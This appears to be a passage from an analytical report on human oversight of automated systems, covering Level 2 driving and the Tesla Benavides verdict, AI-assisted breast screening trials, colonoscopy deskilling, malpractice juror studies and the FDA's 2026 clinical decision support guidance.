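The last column shows results for systems that nudge the car back into its lane. In the 2025 study, the margins of error for the warning and the nudge overlap, so the study is only weak evidence that one is better than the other. Cars that also had continuous lane centring did no better (4.4% fewer crashes, against 5.3% with the nudge alone). The data in all these studies show what equipment a car had but not whether it was on, and Aukema and colleagues cite evidence that drivers may switch lane systems off half the time. If so, the reduction in crashes might be about twice as large when the nudge is on.

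### Who is driving at Level 2

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts cars' automated features into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the car continuously controls either its steering or its speed, and at Level 2 it controls both. At Level 3 it does all the driving in certain conditions, but someone must take over when prompted. At Level 4 no one has to take over within set conditions, and at Level 5 no one has to take over anywhere. Emergency braking is Level 0, even though it can stop the car by itself, because the higher levels require sustained control.

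SAE calls everything up to Level 2 "driver support", even when the car steers itself, because SAE's definition of driving also includes watching the road, recognising hazards and responding to them. At Level 2 the driver is still responsible for those jobs. She must supervise the car the whole time and take over whenever necessary, whether or not it alerts her.

So the label describes the driver's duty better than it describes the work. For steering and speed, a Level 2 car is a tool that performs the task, and the driver reviews what it does. Unlike a bank manager reviewing a file, she can't investigate before deciding. If the car fails to detect a lorry, she has to notice both the lorry and the fact that the car isn't slowing down, early enough to act.

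### Where drivers look

In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) tested whether drivers have more attention to spare for the road when they no longer steer. They pooled 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, that compared ordinary driving with Level 2. About half the studies took place on real roads and the rest in simulators. Vasta and Biondi put the results on a common scale on which 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

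Mental workload hardly changed (0.04, 95% interval −0.08 to 0.15). Supervising the car seems to take about as much effort as driving it, though this depends somewhat on the measure. Drivers tended to rate manual driving as harder, but their reaction times pointed slightly the other way.

With the automation on, however, people spent more time looking at things unrelated to driving and less at the road (0.51). Some of the extra glances were at the instrument panel, which a driver supervising the automation may have good reason to check. But glances to other places off the road also increased (0.40).

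The evidence on phones and other side tasks is weaker. Vasta and Biondi found a small overall increase (0.28), but it came mostly from three simulator samples (0.76). In the seven on-road samples, the increase was 0.11 and could easily have been due to chance. They also found signs that journals had published a skewed selection of results on side tasks and workload, though not on glances. In two of the road studies, drivers who already knew the system spent more of their time on side tasks when it was on, so tests on new users may understate the problem.

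These findings show people doing less of the one job that Level 2 leaves entirely to them. They don't show that Level 2 causes more crashes, because a driver can look away at a safe moment and the car may catch some mistakes that she would have made. Vasta and Biondi mention US guidelines under which a single glance away from the road should last no more than two seconds. At 62 mph, a car covers about 55 metres in that time.

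### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys with Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, switched on when he bent down to pick up his phone. According to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), the car ran a red light and a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

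Angulo and the estate of Benavides sued Tesla. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, against Tesla alone.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. It argues that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The company has also said that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The plaintiffs argue that the jury heard enough evidence to find that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M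 Crash Verdict*).

Outside groups have taken both sides in the case. A manufacturers' association told the court that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce warned that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

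The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the verdict. Failing that, they ask it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which they say Florida law requires. That would limit punitive damages to about $129 million and reduce the total from $243 million to about $172 million. The appeal was still pending in November 2026.

Much of the dispute is about whether Tesla's product made McGee's inattention more likely. If drivers predictably look away when a car steers itself, a manufacturer can plan for it, for instance by monitoring their eyes or restricting where the system works. Vasta and Biondi's results support the general claim that drivers look away, but many of their studies came out after 2019, so they do not show what Tesla should have known before this crash. They also do not show that Autopilot made McGee reach for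 his phone, since people do that in ordinary cars too.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a pattern she saw in accidents involving automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and its maker, even though the operator had little control over what happened. Level 2 driving seems to be a good candidate, since the car steers but the rules make the driver responsible.

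The verdict only partly fits this. The jury put most of the fault on the human, but McGee had a good deal of control. He could have left the phone where it was or pulled over to find it, and he knew that he was not looking at the road. He deserves much of the blame under the usual conditions of knowledge and control, so blaming him does not make him a crumple zone. His best excuse is that he may have taken a bigger risk than he realised. If Tesla led him to think that the car would stop by itself, Tesla bears some of the responsibility for that.

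The $243 million that the jury ordered Tesla to pay also counts against Elish's claim, because a crumple zone is supposed to protect the manufacturer. The jury's percentages can mislead, because shares of fault have to add up to 100% and moral blame does not. A driver can be fully to blame for not looking while a company is also fully to blame for selling a system that it knew would encourage this.

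If Tesla wins its appeal, the blame will fall on McGee alone, as Elish might have predicted. Even then, the case would be a poor test of her idea, because he had so much control. A better test would be a case in which the car swerved without warning and a driver who was watching the road had half a second to correct it.

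## Breast screening: software that marks an image and software that replaces a reader

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Screening programmes offer one every year or two to women without symptoms, to find cancers while they are easier to treat. A radiologist searches the images for anything suspicious, judges whether it could be cancer, and either clears the woman or recalls her for more tests. In a typical European programme, radiologists find five or six cancers for every 1,000 women they screen.

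European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In Germany the two work independently, and if either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague. In southern Sweden the second reader can see the first reader's conclusion. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The second radiologist therefore reads about 2,300 mammograms for each extra cancer found. Many countries are short of breast radiologists.

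Two readers still miss some cancers. Interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, generally have a worse outlook than cancers found at screening. When researchers reviewed the previous mammograms, 20–30% of interval cancers already looked highly suspicious. Programmes therefore hope that software will catch some of these and save some of the second reader's time.

Software can mark suspicious spots for a radiologist, decide which mammograms get one reader or two, or clear mammograms that no person then reads.

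### Marking suspicious spots

Software that marks an image leaves most of the task with the radiologist. It runs its own search and marks what it finds, but the radiologist still searches the whole image, judges each spot and decides whether to recall the woman.

US clinics began using marking software, known as computer-aided detection, in the late 1990s, and it became routine. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues published a comparison of hundreds of thousands of US mammograms that radiologists had read with or without the software. They found no gain in accuracy when radiologists used it.

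One likely reason is that cancer is rare. Suppose 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, and the software marks the images of all five but also those of one in ten healthy women. The radiologist then sees about 100 false marks along with the five correct ones, and may get into the habit of dismissing marks.

Newer programs learn from large collections of images. The makers of Transpara, the program in the Swedish trial, used more than 200,000 examinations to develop and test it. Some were earlier mammograms with visible cancers that radiologists had missed. Even so, Lång and colleagues showed the program's marks only on the roughly 30% of mammograms with the highest risk scores, because they worried that more marks would disturb the radiologists or cause false alarms.

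### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to standard double reading or to reading with Transpara. The computer system that stores the images assigned each woman after her mammogram.

Transpara gave each mammogram in its group a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they read the images once without the software's marks and then again with them. They were told to recall any woman whose mammogram was in the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

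The software thus decided how much human attention each mammogram got, whereas the programme's rules had previously given every mammogram the same amount. For about 70% of the women, it otherwise contributed only a reassuring risk score, and a single radiologist had to find any cancer. For the riskiest 1%, it came close to making the recall decision, because the radiologist needed a reason not to recall them.

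*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main results, the number of interval cancers in each group. The table also gives detection rates for the whole trial, taken from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The table's last three rows come from Lång and colleagues' safety analysis of the first 80,033 women.

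| Outcome | With Transpara | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% |
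| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the Transpara group, about 1.2 per woman instead of 2.1. These figures include the meetings at which they discussed difficult cases. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports that false alarms did not rise significantly in the trial as a whole.

The researchers had decided in advance that the new method would pass if it produced at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading. It produced 12% fewer, with a 95% interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The method passed narrowly, since 18% is just under the limit, but the trial does not establish that interval cancers fell.

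The rise in sensitivity looks more impressive, but it depends on what the extra cancers were. Sensitivity here is

cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers),

which is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5% for the Transpara group. If that group had had as many interval cancers as the other one, its sensitivity would still have been 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76) = 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes simply from finding more cancers at screening.

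Some of those cancers may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. Finding them raises measured sensitivity but exposes her to unnecessary treatment. The Transpara group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women found at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. The other 1.2 must be a mixture of overdiagnosed cancers and cancers that would otherwise have been found later, for instance at the next screening.

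The evidence on the mixture is incomplete. In the safety analysis, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some such cancers never do. The European position paper notes that most of the extra cancers in the full trial were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and it takes this as a sign of real benefit. That seems reasonable, but as Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

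Earlier studies of the same software allow an estimate of how many cancers are missed when women with lower scores have one reader instead of two. In those studies, 87–90% of the cancers that screening found had a score of 10, so only 10–13% would get a single reader under the MASAI rule. If the 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women that a second reader finds were spread in the same way, removing that reader from the lower scores would miss about 0.05 per 1,000, or one cancer for every 20,000 women screened. The true loss could be larger, because cancers that the software scores low may also be hard for the first reader to see, but it would have to be many times larger to cancel the gain of 1.4 per 1,000.

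MASAI tested several changes together, so it does not show which one produced the gain. The gain may have come from the marks, the extra attention to high scores or the instruction to recall the riskiest 1%. A screening programme that copied only the single reading, to save money, could not count on the same result. The trial also used only one AI program and one reading centre, and only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read mammograms alone.

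### PRAIM: a "normal" label and a safety net

The German study, PRAIM, kept both readers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists could choose whether to use a program called Vara.

Vara labelled the least suspicious 57% of mammograms "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It also picked out the most suspicious 1.5% but did not reveal them at first. If the radiologist read one of these and found nothing wrong, an alert appeared with the suspicious area outlined, and she had to decide whether to change her mind. Eisemann and colleagues call this the safety net. The software gave no label or alert for the remaining mammograms, about two in five.

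The label gives the radiologist the software's judgment before she has looked at the image, while the alert checks her judgment after she has made it. The alert is therefore a version of having users commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Holmberg and colleagues doubted that this was enough, but here the alert pointed to a specific place in the image that she could easily look at again.

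Radiologists saw the alert 2,233 times and changed their assessment 1,077 times. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of the cancers found in the AI group. Each mammogram had another reader who might have caught some of these cancers, so Eisemann and colleagues probably go too far when they write that the cancers would otherwise have been missed.

After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it.

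The adjustment matters a great deal because the mammograms were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Radiologists could see the "normal" labels in the list before they chose which viewing software to use. Some read the "normal" mammograms in Vara and then switched to their old viewer for the others, partly because it had better features for examining difficult cases. As a result, the group without AI had more of the suspicious mammograms, and so more cancers to find.

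The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a difference of only 8%. More than half of the reported effect thus comes from the correction. The correction goes in the right direction, and Eisemann and colleagues checked it in several ways, including with a simulation. But it can only balance the groups for things they included in the model. If a radiologist also switched viewers because something else about a mammogram worried her, the comparison could still be biased. Random assignment deals with such reasons even when nobody has thought of them, and for that reason MASAI is stronger evidence than PRAIM, although PRAIM had four times as many women. (Some of Eisemann's co-authors also work for the company that makes Vara.)

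Like MASAI, PRAIM found more cancers with AI. It covered many more radiologists and sites than MASAI, and five makes of mammography machine, so MASAI's result is less likely to have been peculiar to one Swedish centre.

### Mammograms that no person reads

Some researchers have gone further and used software as a reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an arrangement in the ScreenTrustCAD study in which software read mammograms alongside two radiologists who did not know its results. A mammogram that the software scored high enough went to the group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The study also paired the software with one radiologist. According to Eisemann and colleagues, this pair found 4% more cancers and recalled 4% fewer women than two radiologists did. In both arrangements, a person still looked at every mammogram.

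The last step is to let the software clear some mammograms by itself, so that it does the searching, judging and deciding. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the mammograms that Vara labelled "normal". Radiologists would have had 57% less to read, and the programme would have recalled 15% fewer women and found 16.7% more cancers than with standard double reading. The programme would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found among 154,891 "normal" mammograms, but the safety net added many more than that.

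This calculation leaves out any cancer that both the software and the radiologists missed, which would only show up over the following two or three years. The 20 may also understate what attentive readers could find. When both radiologists read without Vara, they found 25 cancers in 107,164 "normal" mammograms, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 in the AI group. The difference may be due to chance, or to how radiologists chose which mammograms went into each group, but it could also arise if the label made them look less carefully. Radiologists using the software spent a median of 16 seconds on "normal" mammograms and 30 seconds on those without a label. Easy images take less time anyway, and the study did not time anyone working without the software, so the label's effect on reading time is unknown.

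At least one trial has tested this approach on patients. In the Spanish AITIC trial, the software assessed low-risk mammograms as normal, according to *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography*, a page from ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara. The company adds that US regulators have not cleared its software for this use.

### When the software is wrong

The screening studies measured the average effect of software that was mostly right. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues tested what happens when the software is wrong by having 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made it up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

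| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. As in the icing experiment, the aid was wrong 30% of the time, far more often than screening software in ordinary use, and no patient's health depended on the answers. The experiment shows that radiologists can be badly misled, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

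A missing mark can also mislead radiologists. In a 2026 experiment by Taib and colleagues, ten British screening radiologists read 60 mammograms with and without AI marks. When the software had missed a cancer, their median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases without it. The study was small and deliberately included many software errors. The result still matters for MASAI, because a radiologist reading alone sees a low score and no marks on most of her mammograms, and has no second reader to correct the error if the score is wrong.

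Human advice can have the same effect. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received identical wrong advice, labelled as from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally under both labels. A second reader who sees the first reader's conclusion, as in southern Sweden, may therefore be less independent than she appears. MASAI compared the software with that arrangement, and the software might have done less well against two readers who worked separately.

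### Doctors who go back to working without it

Software might also make doctors worse at the work they do without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Software that marks possible growths on the screen raises this share, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another.

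Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres that had started using the software routinely. They compared examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

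Nobody randomly assigned doctors or patients, so a seasonal pattern or an existing trend could have produced the same fall. Doctors who have the software may also prefer to use it for patients who seem likely to have adenomas, which would leave fewer to find in the examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for several such factors, but they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill would last. The result justifies a better study, but it is weak evidence that the software had made these doctors less skilled.

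Suppose that the fall is real. The software could still do more good than harm if doctors use it often enough. If it adds 9 percentage points when it is on, and doctors find 6 points fewer when it is off, then a centre that uses it for a share f of its examinations comes out ahead when

9f > 6(1 − f),

that is, when f is more than 40%. (The two figures come from different countries, so this is only a rough guide.) A centre that relied on the software for nearly everything would gain overall, but it would be worse off on the day the software failed.

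MASAI could not have detected a similar loss of skill among radiologists. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so they worked without AI in about half their sessions throughout the trial. Their skills may decline more in a programme that uses software for every mammogram.

### Who answers for a missed cancer

Software leaves a record of what it flagged, and a patient's lawyer can use that record. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Bernstein and colleagues tested how much difference this makes. They asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain, and in the other, an abnormality in the chest.

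In the brain case, 56% of jurors sided with the patient when the scenario did not mention AI. The share was 50% when AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when AI had found it and the radiologist had not. Information about the AI's errors made jurors more lenient toward the radiologist. When AI had also missed the bleeding and the researchers told jurors how often its "normal" results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient.

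Jurors can reasonably judge a radiologist more harshly for missing a cancer after a warning, because she had a reason to look again. But they see only the one warning that turned out to be right. In PRAIM, only about one in eleven of the alerts that radiologists saw led to a cancer diagnosis, so a radiologist who dismissed an alert was usually making a defensible decision. A jury that does not know this will find it hard to judge her fairly.

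Fear of such verdicts could lead radiologists to accept every alert. If the radiologists in PRAIM had recalled every woman for whom they saw an alert, they could have recalled up to 1,700 women in addition to the about 11,600 they did recall. Most of the additional women would probably have had no cancer.

Whether a radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result also affects the verdict. In a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% found against a radiologist who looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when she had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. PRAIM's safety net already uses the second procedure.

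These were short written scenarios, without the expert testimony or jury discussion of a real trial. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues also point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026) that in some countries court-appointed experts, not lay jurors, decide liability. In a September 2026 article cited by Sánchez, Sokol reports that the body that handles negligence claims for the health service in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

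Neither experiment covers a woman whose mammogram got only one reader because the software scored it low, and the law on this is unsettled. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* explains that traditional doctrine holds the clinician liable, but that AI spreads the decision among clinicians, developers, manufacturers and hospitals. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

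Moral responsibility depends on which step went wrong. The radiologist who read the mammogram is responsible for reading it with proper care, even if the software gave it a low score. The programme is responsible for the absence of a second reader, because it decided that mammograms scoring 9 or below needed only one. The radiologist is not responsible for that, since she did not choose the rule and may have had no power to ask for a second reader. The manufacturer shares the programme's responsibility if the software performs worse than the company led the programme to believe.

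The programme may have a good defence. Negligence usually means falling short of the accepted standard of care, and where guidelines recommend two readers, a programme that provides only one has to justify the change. It can do so with the MASAI results if it uses the software in much the same way and checks that its own results are similar.

The patient may also find it hard to prove that the lack of a second reader made a difference. If a second reader finds an additional 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, and both readers together miss 1.76 (the interval-cancer rate under double reading in MASAI), then the second reader catches only 0.44 / (0.44 + 1.76) = 20% of the cancers that the first reader misses. A court deciding whether a second reader would more likely than not have found the cancer would usually have to answer no, unless the cancer was plainly visible on the image. In that case the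 first reader should have seen it too, which strengthens the claim against the first reader.

If the software clears a mammogram and no human reads it, the software is working as a filter, and only the screening programme and the manufacturer are responsible for a missed cancer.

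## Clinical software: the United States test of whether a doctor can check the reasons

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device. Its maker has to follow Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, and often has to show the agency that the software works before selling it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software for health professionals, partly on the condition that they can check the reasons for its advice. The idea is that a doctor who can check the reasons will catch the software's mistakes, so the FDA has less need to look for them first.

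### The four criteria

Software must meet all four of the Act's criteria to be exempt. The FDA (2026) explains its interpretation of these criteria in guidance that is not legally binding.

The first criterion rules out software that analyses medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors. A pattern means repeated measurements, so software that uses one blood glucose result from a laboratory can still meet the criterion, but software that analyses the stream of readings from a glucose sensor is a device. Programs that read mammograms are also devices, whether they mark a spot for a radiologist or judge a mammogram normal without one.

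Under the second criterion, the software must work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results, a radiologist's written report or published studies. Under the third, it must support a health professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. It can list and rank options, but it cannot replace or direct the professional's judgment. Software that advises patients does not qualify, so a program that patients with diabetes use to calculate their insulin dose is a device.

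The fourth criterion is that the professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. In one of the FDA's examples, a program that ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies is exempt because it gives the doctor the full reports, summarises how strong each study is and shows which ones best match her patient. In another, a program ranks treatments for depression in much the same way, but it is a device because it does not provide the full reports or identify the studies that match the patient.

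These criteria only partly match the distinction between supplying information and performing part of a task. A program that measures a shadow on a scan is a device, while one that proposes a whole treatment plan from a patient's records may go unregulated, although it does more of the doctor's work. The fourth criterion comes closest to the distinction, but it concerns only what the doctor is able to do. The software is still exempt if she never opens the studies and leaves the ranking to it.

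### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued its first final guidance on these criteria in September 2022 and replaced it on 6 January 2026. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the two versions and notes that the agency did not ask for public comments on the new one.

The biggest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA treated this software as a device. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that developers therefore seemed to need a list of options for every case, even when only one made sense. The agency now applies "enforcement discretion" if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. The software is still legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules.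 One example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Because the agency has not changed its reading of the law, it could withdraw this policy later.

Covington notes that the FDA does not define how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. This is a serious gap, because ruling out other options is a large part of choosing a treatment. If the software does that and shows the doctor the one option left, it moves from listing options (level 2 on the ten-level scale) to suggesting one (level 4). She can check the reasons for the antibiotic on her screen and still not think of the one the software ruled out.

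The FDA also relaxed its treatment of risk scores. In 2022 it regarded any risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic output, which made the software a device. It now leaves some of this software unregulated, including a program that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same program would face regulation if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours. Another unregulated program estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. A developer cannot tell from these examples whether a score covering the next two weeks would be regulated.

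The 24-hour example reflects the FDA's view of urgent decisions. In 2022 the FDA held that software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion. It now holds that such software fails the fourth, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the reasons, and adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. The result for developers is much the same, but the new argument is better because a shortage of time clearly affects whether someone can check a recommendation. The FDA has still not defined "time-critical".

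The FDA has revised the text once since then. The version of 6 January still referred to time-critical decisions under the third criterion, which the National Law Review thought might be an oversight. The FDA deleted the reference in a corrected version on 29 January, but several of its examples still list urgent software as failing both criteria. In September 2026 the FDA's page for the guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, gave the January text as final.

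### A sepsis system in three versions

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It can kill quickly, so doctors try to start antibiotics early. But its first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, have many other causes. Suppose a hospital can choose among three programs that use the same patient records. The first plots laboratory results over time. The second lists possible next steps, such as taking blood cultures, giving fluids or starting antibiotics, with the test results and guideline passages that support each one. The third displays "Sepsis risk 82%. Start antibiotics now."

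| Criterion | Plots results | Lists options with reasons | Gives a score and an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Met if it does not interpret the trend | Met if it uses only separate results and notes | Met if it uses only separate results and notes |
| 2. Medical information | Met | Met | Met |
| 3. Supports a professional's decision | Met | Met | Not met |
| 4. Reasons open to review | No recommendation to review | Not met if the decision is urgent | Not met |
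| Likely status | Exempt | Device in an emergency, perhaps exempt otherwise | Device |

The first program may not need these criteria, because the Cures Act separately exempts software that only stores or displays laboratory results. The program could lose that exemption if it began to interpret the trend. For example, the FDA treats 24 hours of results from a blood test for heart damage as a pattern when software uses them to estimate the size of a heart attack.

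The second program would probably count as a device in an emergency department, even though it offers options, cites its sources and shows the patient's results, and so seems to be what Congress wanted to exempt. A doctor who suspects sepsis has to decide fast, and the FDA does not accept that she can review the reasons in time. A similar list could be exempt if it were meant to help her review a stable patient's antibiotics two days later, when she would have time to read it.

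The third program is clearly a device, because the FDA's examples of devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a professional. Enforcement discretion does not cover the program, even if antibiotics are the only appropriate treatment, because it fails the fourth criterion. Without the instruction, the program would still be a device, because the alert would still give a specific diagnosis for an urgent decision.

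Hospitals have nevertheless used sepsis scores that the FDA had not cleared. In 2022 MedTech Dive reported that one of them, from the health-records company Epic, had performed worse than advertised in a study at the University of Michigan's medical centre. That study, Wong and colleagues' *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), examined 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The software flagged 6,971 stays but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases, or 33%.

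These figures also show why doctors might not check the reasons for an alert. If a doctor spent ten minutes on each one, she would spend

6,971 × 10 / 843 = 83 minutes

for every case of sepsis that the software caught. Even a conscientious doctor would be tempted to skim.

### Whether doctors catch the mistakes

The fourth criterion protects patients only if doctors check the reasons and notice mistakes. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary AI model, and others with predictions from a model the researchers had biased to overdiagnose a disease in patients with a particular feature,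 such as old age. Some clinicians also saw an explanation, a chest X-ray that highlighted the areas with the most influence on the prediction.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help added or removed.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

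The explanations could have exposed the bias by highlighting parts of the image that had nothing to do with the disease. But they recovered only about two of the 11 points lost with the biased model, and even that could be due to chance.

Suppose a hospital does not know whether the model it has bought is biased. On these figures, predictions alone improve its diagnoses on average if the probability of bias is below 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 20%. With explanations, the limit rises to 4.4 / (4.4 + 9.1) = 33%. The margins of error are wide, so the explanations may not have helped at all. If they did help, they would still be a poor substitute for testing the model for bias before use.

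Highlighting is a crude explanation because it shows which part of an image affected the result but not why. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction. Adding highlights raised it to 88.5%, but the further increase was not statistically significant.

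Written reasons might work better, because a doctor can compare them with what she knows. The evidence so far is not encouraging. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. When the model's answers were biased, the benefit shrank markedly, and adding its written step-by-step reasoning did not restore it. These doctors had several options and reasons to read, which is roughly what the FDA wants them to have. (The FDA also expects developers to identify the sources behind a recommendation, and a doctor may find errors more easily in a cited guideline than in a model's own account of its reasoning.)

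In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested how far doctors follow a language model's mistakes. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned each physician to get either correct suggestions or suggestions to which they had added clinically significant errors. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the model, and those who got the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower.

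These physicians had training and were free to ignore the model, so the result is a reason for caution about relying on either safeguard. But the comparison group received correct advice, which may have improved their performance and accounted for part of the gap. Showing that wrong advice does harm also requires a comparison with doctors working alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites an experiment that made this comparison with 223 health professionals and found that wrong advice significantly reduced their accuracy below its unaided level. Newer models than GPT-4o probably make fewer mistakes, but that does not show whether doctors would catch the ones that remain.

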